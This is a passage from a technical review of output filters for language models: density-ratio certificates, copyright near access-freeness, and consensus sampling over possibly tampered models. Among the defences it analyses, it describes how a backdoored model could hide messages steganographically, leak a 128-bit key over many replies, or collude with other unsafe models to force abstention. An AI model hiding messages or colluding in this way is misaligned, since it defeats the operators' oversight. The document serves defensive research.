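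A larger density model helped only up to a point. Emde and colleagues compared versions with 27, 60 and 184 million parameters, setting each to reject 10% of medical answers. The guaranteed limit on the probability of a typical off-topic answer was 10²⁴, 10³⁵ and 10³³ times lower than the generator's own probability for it, respectively. The researchers suspect that the largest model overfitted its limited training data.

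Likelihood can also fail when a model scores its own output. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber et al., 2026) tested a model trained to summarise BBC news on other material. The perplexity of its summaries detected the change with an average AUROC of 0.64, and only 0.42 for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A known failure helps explain this result. Given a CNN article, such a model may write only "All images are copyrighted", a short stock sentence that can easily have a high probability. A detector that used the model's internal representations of each token reached an average of 0.96. The test used one model's likelihood rather than a ratio, but it shows that a text's probability can leave out much of what the network has computed about it.

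Studies of AI-text detectors show how much results depend on the data. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that AI text had 0.24 to 0.45 times the perplexity of human text, and detectors based on this difference reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.93. The size of the scoring model made little difference. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured perplexity on 200 texts and found a smaller gap, with a perplexity of 30 for AI text and 40 for human text. Binoculars, a detector that uses a ratio of perplexities, had an AUROC of 0.217 in that study, which means it ranked most pairs of AI and human texts in the wrong order.

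Using a ratio instead of a likelihood can correct a bias but make a detector worse at recognising some AI text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that a detector using likelihood alone wrongly flagged formal human writing as AI-generated, because formal prose is predictable. Dividing the likelihood by an estimate of the text's probability as human writing removed this bias. The AUROC for formal against informal human writing fell from 0.78 to 0.51, so the detector treated the two almost equally. But the detector also became worse at recognising text from AI models other than those it was built for.

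### Getting the ratio right in practice

Even a perfect density model doesn't help if the filter computes the ratio wrongly, for example by ignoring the temperature or top-p sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. If the kept tokens hold 95% of the probability on average, the probabilities before rescaling understate g by a factor of about 28,000 over 200 tokens. The true limit on a text's probability is then 28,000 times looser than the operator believes.

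An operator who runs the generator can easily fix this by recording the probabilities after applying the temperature and discarding tokens. Emde and colleagues avoided the problem in their medical experiment by using a temperature of 1 and keeping every token. Very low temperatures cause a different problem. At temperature 0 the generator always writes the same reply to a given prompt, so g is 1. The filter then rejects nearly any long reply unless the cap is very large, and drawing again doesn't help because it produces the same reply.

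The generator and the density model may use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. A filter on whole texts can turn the generator's tokens back into characters and retokenise them for the density model. Any cap that depends on length should then count characters or bytes, because the two token counts differ. Methods that compare the models token by token need a shared vocabulary, so He and colleagues built TinyComma with Llama 3.1's tokeniser. Their byte-level alternative takes roughly four times as many steps, because an English token is about four bytes long.

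A model can produce the same string through several tokenisations. For example, it can write "cat" as one token or as "c" followed by "at". The probability of the string is the sum over all its tokenisations. If the filter uses g for only the tokenisation it drew, each one gets its own allowance of d(y)/M. A harmful text with d(y) = 0.001 should have a limit of 0.01 per try at M = 0.1, but eight possible tokenisations raise that limit to 0.08, and long texts have vastly more than eight.

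One simple remedy is to reject any draw whose tokens differ from the tokeniser's standard split of the same text, so that only one token sequence per string can be accepted. Another, if the models share a tokeniser, is to score the same token sequence under both. The allowances for a string's different splits then add up to no more than the string's total probability under d, divided by M.

A company that sells access to a model may return only the text, without its probability g(y). The operator can't recover g(y) by repeated sampling, because a long reply might never appear twice. Replacing g(y) with an upper bound would preserve the ceiling, but the only bound guaranteed to hold for every text is 1, which would make the filter reject almost everything. The operator could use a similar open model's probabilities instead, but the ceiling would no longer be guaranteed. The only full remedy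 is for the provider to release the probabilities or run the filter itself.

**Hidden reasoning.** Many models write a long reasoning text r before their answer y, and the user sees only the answer. Its probability is a sum over every reasoning text the model could have written:

g(y|x) = Σ g(r|x) × g(y|x, r).

Nobody can compute this sum for a long reasoning text. Estimating it from a sample of reasoning texts is unreliable because rare texts that the sample misses may contribute most of the sum. Estimating the truncation error from the generator's draws is unreliable for the same reason.

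The filter's ceiling doesn't need the sum, however. The operator can treat the reasoning as part of the prompt and use g(y|x, r) for the reasoning the model actually wrote. The probability of returning y on one try is then

Σ g(r|x) × min(g(y|x, r), d(y)/M) ≤ d(y)/M,

because the limit holds for each reasoning text and therefore for their average.

Using an answer's probability given the reasoning, instead of its overall probability, leads to more rejections. Suppose four reasoning texts are equally likely, and each always leads to a different answer. Each answer then has an overall probability of 0.25, but a probability of 1 given its reasoning. If d gives each answer 0.2 and M is 0.8, a filter using the overall probability would accept every draw, while one using the probability given the reasoning would accept only a quarter. Rejections would increase most for models that draft their answers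 in full while reasoning, because the final answer is then almost certain. The method also needs the answer's probability given the reasoning, so it fails if the provider hides that too.

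## What can a filter with one trusted density model guarantee?

The filter's probability of returning a text is at most K times the text's probability under the density model. K is c/A(M) if the filter draws until it accepts something, and T × c if it abstains after T rejections. The same limit holds for any set of texts, so if K is 1,000 and the density model writes something harmful once in a billion texts, the filter returns something harmful at most once in a million. The limit holds even if a prompt completely changes what the generator writes.

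The limit is useful only if K stays the same for every prompt and the density model makes the harm very rare whatever the prompt. Researchers have applied the argument to systems that copy copyrighted works and to chatbots that leave their subject. The copyright version doesn't fully meet either condition. The chatbot version meets both for any single text, but its K grows so quickly with length that the guarantee may give no useful limit for a whole subject.

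### Near access-freeness

To win a copyright case in the United States, the owner of a work must show that the defendant had access to it and produced something substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues built a definition around these two requirements. For each copyrighted work C, they assume a "safe" model trained without C. If the safe model happens to write something like C, it does so by coincidence, which copyright law allows. A system is k-near access-free if, for every work C and every prompt x, no text is more than 2^k times as probable as it is under the safe model for C. For any event E, it follows that

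P(output in E | x) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model's output in E | x).

For copyright, E is the event that the output is substantially similar to C. If the safe model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 0.05, it generates the whole passage with probability about 10⁻¹³⁰. With k = 300 bits, the system's chance of reproducing the passage word for word is then at most about 10⁻⁴⁰.

Training a separate safe model for every copyrighted work would cost too much. Vyas and colleagues suggest training a safe model only on vetted data, as Anchored Decoding later did, or only on data older than the work. In their experiments, they split the training data in half and trained a model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it.

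The safe model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so it can assign a high probability to copied text. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, any capable model will repeat it. Vyas and colleagues accept this result and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

### The copyright filter and its acceptance rate

Their algorithm CP-k applies the hard rule with the safe model as d and a cap of c = 2^k, and smooth-CP-k applies the smooth rule with the same cap. If there are several safe models, both algorithms use the lowest probability any of them assigns to the text.

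Both algorithms keep drawing until they accept something, so the acceptance rate enters the guarantee. If A is the acceptance rate for prompt x, the system is near access-free on that prompt with

k_x = k + log₂(1/A).

An acceptance rate of one half adds one bit to the guarantee, and a rate of one in a million adds about 20 bits. The operator chooses k, but the guarantee depends on k_x, which varies by prompt and has no upper limit.

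Under the hard rule, a stricter threshold can weaken the guarantee. In the four-output example, a cap of 1.25 accepts all three harmless outputs. The acceptance rate is 0.95, so after filtering no output is more than 1.25/0.95 = 1.32 times as probable as under the density model. Lowering the cap to 1 cuts the acceptance rate to 0.45, which raises the guaranteed factor to 1/0.45 = 2.22. This can't happen under the smooth rule, because lowering the cap never cuts the acceptance rate by a larger proportion than the cap, so the cap divided by the acceptance rate never rises.

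In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) tested CP-k on a small model that predicts the next word in Stack Overflow posts. Lowering the threshold did not necessarily lower k_x. At a threshold of 1, k_x was still above 1 for most prompts. They attribute this to the distance between their two safe models, which limits how small k_x can get.

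In their main experiment, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two photographs, which stood in for copyrighted works, to CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs. The copies made up about 2% of the enlarged collection. A diffusion model trained on all the data often reproduced the two photographs. They then split the data in half, with one of the two photographs in each half, trained a model on each half, and ran CP-k with k = 500. The filter rejected 3.5% of the generator's pictures, and none of the 2,000 pictures it accepted was a copy.

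None of the 2,000 pictures was a copy, so the true rate of copies is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that the ratio can pick out memorised pictures that appear many times in the training data. The log ratios fell into two separate groups, one of which consisted entirely of copies.

The formal guarantee is harder to interpret. A threshold of 500 bits lets the filtered model produce an image with up to about 10¹⁵⁰ times the safe model's probability. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a given CIFAR-10 photograph with probability around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the filtered model's probability of producing an exact copy is still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. But copyright also covers similar pictures, and nobody knows the safe model's total probability of producing one.

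Their language experiment used pairs of models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, with each model in a pair trained on a different half of a large collection of web text. At each token, they took the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescaled the results to sum to 1. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. For the larger pair, the average k_x per token was only 7% of the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain the next token is. If that held everywhere, the chance of copying a passage would shrink exponentially with its length. But this average comes from random points in the training text, and the two models are likely to differ most on memorised passages.

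### Copying that the definition allows

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that near access-freeness doesn't rule out word-for-word copying. One theorem concerns prompts that describe a work without quoting it. Copyright protects the way a work expresses its ideas, but not the ideas, so anyone may ask a chatbot for rhyming advice about facing life's difficulties. Suppose one of the two half-data models has memorised Dr Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* and always answers this request with the full text. That model gives every other text probability zero, so the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero for everything except the book. The lower probability for the book is tiny, but rescaling raises it to 1, so the combined system recites the book every time.

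This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k_x is enormous for that prompt. The same failure occurs in the four-output example, where a filter that draws until it accepts something always returns the harmful reply. For a long text, a whole-text filter would practically never finish drawing, and with a limit on the number of tries it would abstain.

Systems that rescale at every token have no such protection. If one model gives the next word of a memorised passage a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.05, taking the lower probability for each word leaves the memorised word with 0.05 and all other words together with at most 0.01. Rescaling then gives the memorised word a probability of at least 0.05/0.06, or about 83%.

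Cohen's other theorem concerns repeated queries, and it holds even if k is the same for every prompt. Suppose the safe model returns eight random bits for any prompt, while the real system returns eight bits of its training data, starting at the position given in the prompt. Each reply is 2⁸ times as probable as under the safe model, so the system is near access-free with k = 8. A user can still collect the whole training set eight bits at a time.

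A smaller k only slows this down. With k = 0.1, the system can return the correct bit about 53.6% of the time instead of 50%, and a majority vote over roughly a thousand replies recovers the bit with 99% confidence. Each query has its own allowance of k bits, so the total allowance grows with the number of queries.

These constructions are artificial, and Cohen says near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice. Cohen also reviews tests by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi in which deliberate attacks succeeded against a version of CP-k. That version accepted a fixed share of draws instead of using a fixed threshold, so the theorem of Vyas and colleagues doesn't cover it directly.

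Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object that a defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that a model without access to it would probably have produced the same thing. Cohen agrees that the access argument fails in court, because the defendant did have access to the work through the real model. Any protection the method offers comes from making similar outputs rare.

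Chen and colleagues add practical objections. Someone has to decide whether to exclude one chapter of a Harry Potter book, the whole book or the whole series from the safe model's training data. Removing the original isn't enough, because quotations and fan fiction spread its text across the internet. The definition also leaves the choice of safe model open, so a company with more resources could train a better one and claim a smaller k for the same product. Cohen points out that vetting for licences isn't enough either, because a model trained on a licensed adaptation can copy the original without a licence.

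### Cohen's clean-room proposal

Cohen's alternative is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it does, without seeing the original. The alternative compares what a user produces using the real model with what the same user would have produced using a model trained without the work.

Each copyrighted work has a hypothetical case in which the training data contains neither the work nor anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in every such case, they have at most a probability β of producing something similar to the missing work or to any other work that the data never drew on. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model has at most a probability κ of copying any work. This probability applies to the user's finished product, after any number of prompts, so the definition covers the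 repeated queries that near access-freeness misses.

Cohen proves that differential privacy can provide this protection. Differentially private training adds randomness so that removing any one item from the data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. The theorem also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no more than one item derives from any given copyrighted work. If the data draws on N copyrighted works and δ is zero, the guarantee is

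κ = (e^ε N + 1) × β.

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the factor multiplying β is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk of copying, which needs a β of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts a risk of one in a billion needs a β of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen uses the same examples but gives larger values of β, which don't follow from the formula.) Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Only the 10⁻⁹ is small enough for the wedding toast, and neither is small enough for the novelist.

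The factor N comes from adding up the risks for every work in the data, including works unrelated to what the user is writing, so a more careful analysis could probably lower it. The data requirement is harder to relax. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, which may be enough to fine-tune a model, but considers it hopeless to build one large enough to train a model from scratch. Chen and colleagues conclude that using differential privacy to ensure near access-freeness significantly reduces a model's quality.

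Nobody can check whether a user is blameless, so Cohen suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays for infringement. The model's provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can check.

### A density model that never sees the prompt

Emde and colleagues avoid two weaknesses of the copyright filter in VALID, the algorithm behind their medical chatbot. Their density model, which they call the guide, never sees the prompt, so d(y) is the same whatever the user writes. VALID also abstains after T tries, which keeps the acceptance rate out of the guarantee. It works as follows:

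1. Draw a text y from the generator and count its tokens, N.
2. Return y if log₂(g(y|x)/d(y)) is at most k × N.
3. Otherwise draw again, up to T tries in total.
4. Abstain if none of the T texts passes.

For every prompt x, this gives

P(the filter returns y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × d(y).

The threshold is proportional to N because log ratios grow with length. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that gives each token a probability of 0.1 in both medical and off-topic answers. The guide gives each token 0.05 in medical answers and 0.01 in off-topic ones. The ratio g/d is then 2^N for a medical answer and 10^N for an off-topic one. A fixed cap of 1,000 would reject every medical answer of ten tokens or more and accept off-topic answers of up to three tokens. A cap of 4^N, which is k = 2, accepts the medical answers and rejects the off-topic ones at every length.

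The cap grows with length, but the guide's probability for off-topic text usually shrinks faster. In this example with T = 1, the limit for an off-topic text is (4 × 0.01)^N, which is about 10⁻¹⁴ for 10 tokens and 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for 100. In general, the limit tightens with length if the guide's typical token probability is below 2^(−k) and loosens if it is above.

Emde and colleagues define two kinds of guarantee. An atomic certificate is an upper limit on the probability of one particular text, valid for every prompt. A domain certificate is the largest atomic certificate among all forbidden texts. The operator decides which texts to forbid. A tax-fraud plan clearly belongs on the list, and an operator might also include love poems to avoid paying to generate them.

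### How tight are the certificates?

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. They trained each guide from scratch on text from its own subject.

| Subject | Generator | Guide's parameters | Off-topic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 34 million | Film reviews, other short texts and an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 109 million | The same texts and newsgroup posts on other subjects |
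| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions |

The first tests applied the filter to existing texts. With k set so that the filter rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts had a certificate below 10⁻¹⁰ in all three cases. For the medical chatbot, the median certificate was 10²⁴ times lower than the probability Llama gave the same text in reply to an ordinary question. With a single try, a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ for the off-topic test set required rejecting 15% of medical answers.

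The results were weaker for answers Llama wrote itself. The table shows how many times lower the certificate was than Llama's probability for its off-topic answers, again with one try.

| Medical answers rejected | Lowest tenth of off-topic answers, at most | Median | Highest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁴³ |
| 5% | 10⁻⁴² | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶² |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 10³³ | 10²²⁹ |
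| 20% | 10³ | 10⁵⁰ | 10³⁰² |

A value below 1 means that the certificate is higher than the generator's probability, so the hard rule accepts the text. The filter therefore accepted more than half of Llama's off-topic answers when it rejected 1% of medical answers, and more than a tenth when it rejected 10%. But with existing texts, one threshold had rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of medical ones. A real filter judges only the generator's own answers, so the table better indicates what an operator can expect.

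Allowing five tries instead of one roughly halved the number of medical questions the filter rejected, while every certificate rose only fivefold. If rejections were independent, the drop would have been much larger, for example from 10% to one in 100,000, so the filter must reject nearly every answer to some questions.

The chatbot's usefulness depends heavily on how well the guide's training data matches the questions. With a domain certificate of 10⁻¹⁰, the chatbot scored 47.7% on PubMedQA, whose questions match this data. Emde and colleagues also tested it on the medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. It scored 14.1% with the same certificate, and only 37.1% with a certificate of 1, a bound that any system meets. The guide gave many correct MMLU answers probabilities as low as those of off-topic text, so the filter rejected them.

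*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of failure to the guide's limited training and proposes guides pretrained on general text. A pretrained guide should recognise more good answers. But it may also be able to write about tax fraud, and any probability it gives to off-topic text raises the certificates.

Because the guide ignores the prompt, its probabilities also don't reflect whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax chatbot, the guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is how often a tax report is due or how often to shower. They suggest training the generator to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the text the guide scores would include the word "shower". They describe their method as suited to "shushing" a model, not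 aligning it, and repeating the subject doesn't help with wrong answers on the right subject, which the guide often can't distinguish from correct ones.

### A limit on each text, not on the subject

The certificates limit the probability of each forbidden text separately. An operator also wants to know the probability that the chatbot produces a tax-fraud plan in any wording, and that probability can be far higher.

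In the medical test on existing texts, k = 5.35 gave the best separation. This k allows a factor of 2^5.35, or about 41, per token, and about 10¹⁶¹ over 100 tokens. (Emde and colleagues never state the base of their logarithm, but their theorem uses powers of 2. If their k came from natural logarithms, the factor over 100 tokens would be about 10²³².) If the guide gives each token of a 100-token tax-fraud plan a probability of 0.01, the plan's probability under the guide is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Its certificate with one try is then about 10⁻³⁹, so small that nobody will ever see that exact text.

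Now suppose that three words would do equally well at each position. There are then 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, versions of the plan, and their certificates add up to about 6 × 10⁸. Because this sum is above 1, it is useless as a limit on the probability of producing any one of the versions.

The actual risk can be as bad as the sum suggests. If the generator chooses evenly among the three words at each position, each version has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, far below its certificate. The filter accepts all of them, so it returns a tax-fraud plan every time without violating any certificate.

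The real guide usually does better than this, because the filter rejects most off-topic answers at stricter thresholds. But that result comes from measurements on ordinary questions, and the certificates don't guarantee it for every prompt.

Emde and colleagues recognise that adding up the certificates would limit the total risk, but they do not do so because the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. They use the largest certificate instead, because they can estimate it from a finite sample of forbidden texts.

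Even this estimate is optimistic, because a forbidden text outside the sample may have a higher certificate than any text in it. The medical sample also left out answers shorter than ten tokens, most of which the researchers considered ambiguous, and short texts are the hardest to certify. With k = 5.35 and a guide probability of 0.01 per token, the limit is about one in 8,000 for a ten-token text and 10⁻³⁹ for a 100-token text.

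Repeated queries raise every limit because each query gives the filter up to T new chances to return a given text. After Q queries, the limit is Q × T × 2^(kN) × d(y). Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year. If its operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they recommend a domain certificate of about 10⁻⁹. That is enough for one particular text, but if a thousand forbidden texts each had a probability of 10⁻⁹ per request, the service would return about 300 forbidden responses a year.

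If the cap c didn't grow with length, the chance of returning anything forbidden would be at most T × c × d(F), where d(F) is the guide's total probability of writing a forbidden text. An operator could estimate d(F) by sampling from the guide and reading the results. If 10,000 samples contained nothing forbidden, d(F) would be below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. With c = 100 and one try (T = 1), no prompt could then produce a forbidden answer more than 3% of the time.

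A fixed cap also rejects long, good answers. If the generator gives each token of a good answer twice the probability that the guide does, the ratio over 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For a 100-token answer to pass a cap of 100, the generator's token probabilities could be at most 4.7% higher than the guide's on average. A guide that close to the generator on medical answers would have to be nearly as good a medical model as the generator.

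## What if no single model can be trusted as the density model?

The guarantees so far assume that an operator can identify one density model that almost never writes anything harmful. Suppose the operator has three capable models and suspects that someone has tampered with one, but doesn't know which. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, show how to combine the models so that the result is nearly as safe as the good ones, without knowing which those are. Their method, consensus sampling, favours texts that several of the models could plausibly have written, and abstains if it finds none.

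The main concern is harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or paragraph (steganography), or plant a security hole in working code. No practical test catches every such case. But to hide a long message, a model has to concentrate its probability on the few texts that encode it, so it gives those texts far higher probabilities than a model that isn't hiding one would.

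### How consensus sampling works

There are k models, and the operator assumes that at least s of them are safe. (Here k counts models and is no longer a threshold.) For each prompt:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a text y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
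4. Otherwise start again, up to R tries in total. (R is the T of earlier sections.)
5. Abstain if every try fails.

The average of the s smallest numbers in a list can't exceed the average of the whole list, so the fraction in step 3 is never above 1. In the notation used so far, the generator g is an even mixture of the k models, and the average of the s smallest probabilities is a score P(y) with an unknown total Z. Since P(y) ≤ g(y) for every text, the operator can always use B = 1 and doesn't have to search for a bounding constant. If the filter kept drawing until it accepted a text, it would sample exactly from d(y) = P(y)/Z, with M = 1/Z.

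The table applies this to an example with four possible outputs and three models. Models A and B are safe, and model C almost always gives the harmful reply. The operator sets s = 2.

| Output | A | B | C | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.05 | 0.2250 | 0.3167 | 0.711 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.05 | 0.1750 | 0.2500 | 0.700 |
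| 3 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.0995 | 0.1327 | 0.750 |
| 4 (harmful) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0010 | 0.3007 | 0.003 |

Suppose the first try picks C, and C writes the harmful reply. The two smallest probabilities the models assign to that reply are both 0.001, and the average of all three is 0.3007, so the filter accepts it about one time in 300. Across all replies, the averages of the two smallest probabilities add up to Z = 0.5005, so about half of all tries succeed. With five tries, the filter abstains 3.1% of the time and returns the harmful reply 0.19% of the time. Returning the text of a randomly chosen model would give the harmful reply 30% of the time.

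The choice of s affects both how safe the filter is and how often it abstains. With s = 3, the filter accepts every draw and is no safer than picking a model at random. With s = 1, it uses only the smallest probability, much like the copyright algorithm of Vyas and colleagues that inspired the method. Z then falls to 0.101, and the filter abstains 59% of the time. C could make the filter abstain every time by assigning zero probability to everything that A and B write.

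The method also tends to discard an excellent answer that only one model would write. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the model that looks best may be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency adopted years before it turned out to contain a backdoor.

### The limit on risk

The probability that one try returns y is g(y) × P(y)/g(y) = P(y), so the probability over R tries is at most R × P(y). The s smallest probabilities of y have an average no higher than the average over any particular s models, including the safest ones. Adding up over all harmful texts gives

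P(output is harmful) ≤ R × (average probability of harm among the safest s models).

This holds for every prompt and every definition of harm, even an unwritten one, whatever the other k − s models do. In the example, the limit is 5 × 0.001 = 0.5%. The true figure, 0.19%, is lower because later tries happen only if earlier ones fail. The exact multiplier is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z, or about 2 here, so extra tries add little risk when the models agree often.

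Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule can abstain less often without loosening the worst-case limit relative to some set of s models.

The limit is a multiple of the safe models' own risk, so it helps only if that risk is tiny. Kalai, in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, points out that today's models may have about a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and ten times that isn't a useful limit. The method is better suited to hidden messages and backdoors, which an honest model should almost never produce by chance. An attacker would have to plant a secret trigger phrase in more than k − s of the models for it to work, whereas one jailbreak prompt often works on many models at once.

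The method also limits how much information a tampered model can leak. Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling is equivalent to a procedure in which the safe models write R texts and the tampered models can influence only which text the filter returns or whether it abstains. A choice among R + 1 options conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 4 bits for R = 15. But the limit applies to each reply separately, so a tampered model could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 32 replies.

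All of this assumes that the filter has the models' true probabilities. The theorem does not cover a tampered model that could give the filter false probabilities.

### Abstention depends on overlap

The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R. Z is 1 if all the models are identical, and 0 if no text has positive probability under more than k − s of them.

If more than half of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap, the others can't reduce Z to zero. In the example, only C can give a text a lower probability than both A and B do. The second-smallest probability is therefore at least the smaller of A's and B's, and the average of the two smallest is at least half of that. Summed over all texts, this makes Z at least half the overlap between A and B. Their overlap is 0.9, so Z is at least 0.45.

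Kalai and colleagues consider two safe models out of three, with an overlap of only 0.2. The probability of abstaining after R tries is at most 0.9^R, which is 12% for 20 tries. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 tries, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the safe models' risk.

If the two safe models are identical and the third shares nothing with them, Z is one half and each extra try halves the abstention rate. Real language models may overlap far less, because small disagreements multiply over a long text. Suppose the safe models, A and B, are the two from the two-word example, where one chooses evenly between the words and the other chooses them 65% to 35%. Their overlap over 200 tokens is about 3%. If the third model, C, shares nothing with them, Z is about 1.5%, and the filter needs about 150 tries to cut the abstention rate to 10%.

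Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation, and note that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. But Kalai and colleagues also give a reason to expect more overlap. A model that has used one punctuation style in the first half of a text will usually keep using it, so two models with different punctuation habits may in effect disagree once per text rather than at every comma.

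They also suggest several ways to raise overlap:

- **Shorter answers.** Models overlap more on yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and other tightly specified outputs.
- **A common writer.** A small model that is unlikely to hide anything could write the answer, using short hints from the large models.
- **A looser test.** Multiplying every acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the risk limit by 2^L as well. With L = 10, that is a factor of about a thousand. Kalai and colleagues argue that this may be tolerable in practice, because an attacker who doesn't know the safe models' distributions would struggle to exploit the looser limit.

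### A test on fine-tuned models

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran consensus sampling on sets of four models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B. All the models learned to label short requests in a fixed format. Some also learned from harmful medical advice, and the rest from sound advice. The filter had up to 20 tries per request.

| Models trained on harmful advice | s | Labels returned, of 360 | Medical answers returned, of 80 | Harmful answers |
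|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 | 78 | 1 |

With s = 1, the filter returned about nine in ten of the short labels but almost none of the medical answers. At this setting, a very low probability from any one of the four models is enough to block a text, and one of them nearly always gave free-form medical advice such a probability. With s = 3, the filter still accepts a text two times in three when two models give it the same nonzero probability and the other two give it zero.

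The last row is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the method would work with independently built models. The three good models learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they overlapped unusually well. The theorem doesn't explain the low rate of harm, because its limit is 20 times the rate of those three models. They gave harmful advice in about 4% of their own answers, which puts the limit at 83%.

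In another test, Narang and colleagues trained one model to begin its replies with "Eagle:" and another to begin with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with 64 tries for each. The different first words left almost no overlap between the two models' output distributions, however similar the rest of their replies were.

Narang and colleagues prefer to check agreement at each token. One of their rules starts from the original model's next-token probabilities and changes them only where all the fine-tuned models moved in the same direction. With this rule, every request got an answer. Even when three of the four models were fine-tuned on harmful advice, only 3 of the 80 medical answers were harmful. But the operator has to trust the original model as a fallback, and a rule that rescales probabilities at every token has no ceiling like the one above for whole texts.

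Neither method catches a fault that all the models share, and a ratio test with one density model misses such a fault for the same reason. Shared faults are common on hard questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered questions from two benchmarks. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, but only 76.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The test compared final answers, not probabilities, but consensus sampling would also tend to accept a wrong answer that all four models favour.

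### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and that unsafe models can collude to make it worse by giving safe answers very low probabilities. It proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always answers. The first R tries are the same as before. If they all fail, the method chooses among the rejected texts in what the paper calls the trace phase:

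1. Keep the s rejected texts with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than s.
2. For each, add up the k − s largest probabilities that any models gave it.
3. Return the text with the largest sum.

The paper proves that

P(output is harmful) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns something harmful. It treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling. If it is negligible, there was hardly any abstention to eliminate. If it is large, the safety of the method depends on ρ, which the proof doesn't limit. In the paper's own experiments, ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72 to 83% of runs.

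Steps 2 and 3 can also favour a tampered model, because it can give its chosen text a probability near 1. In the three-model example with five tries, the trace phase begins 3.1% of the time, and about 60% of the rejected draws are the harmful reply. In about a third of trace phases, at least four of the five draws are the harmful reply. Step 1 then keeps it as one of two texts, and it wins because C gives it a probability of 0.9. This raises the overall probability of a harmful reply from 0.19% to 1.2%, above the 0.5% limit that holds with abstention. With R = 1, the method always returns its first draw, so the reply is harmful 30% of the time.

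The experiments are simulations. The probability distributions of the safe models come from Qwen models' outputs on two sets of harmful requests, and those of the unsafe models are altered versions of these. The paper reports a "safe rate" about five times higher than that of ordinary consensus sampling. This is the share of requests for which a safe model wrote the answer, so every abstention lowers it. Separating abstentions from answers written by unsafe models gives a different picture:

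| Setting | Method | Safe model's answer | Unsafe model's answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Ordinary | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Ordinary | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Ordinary | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

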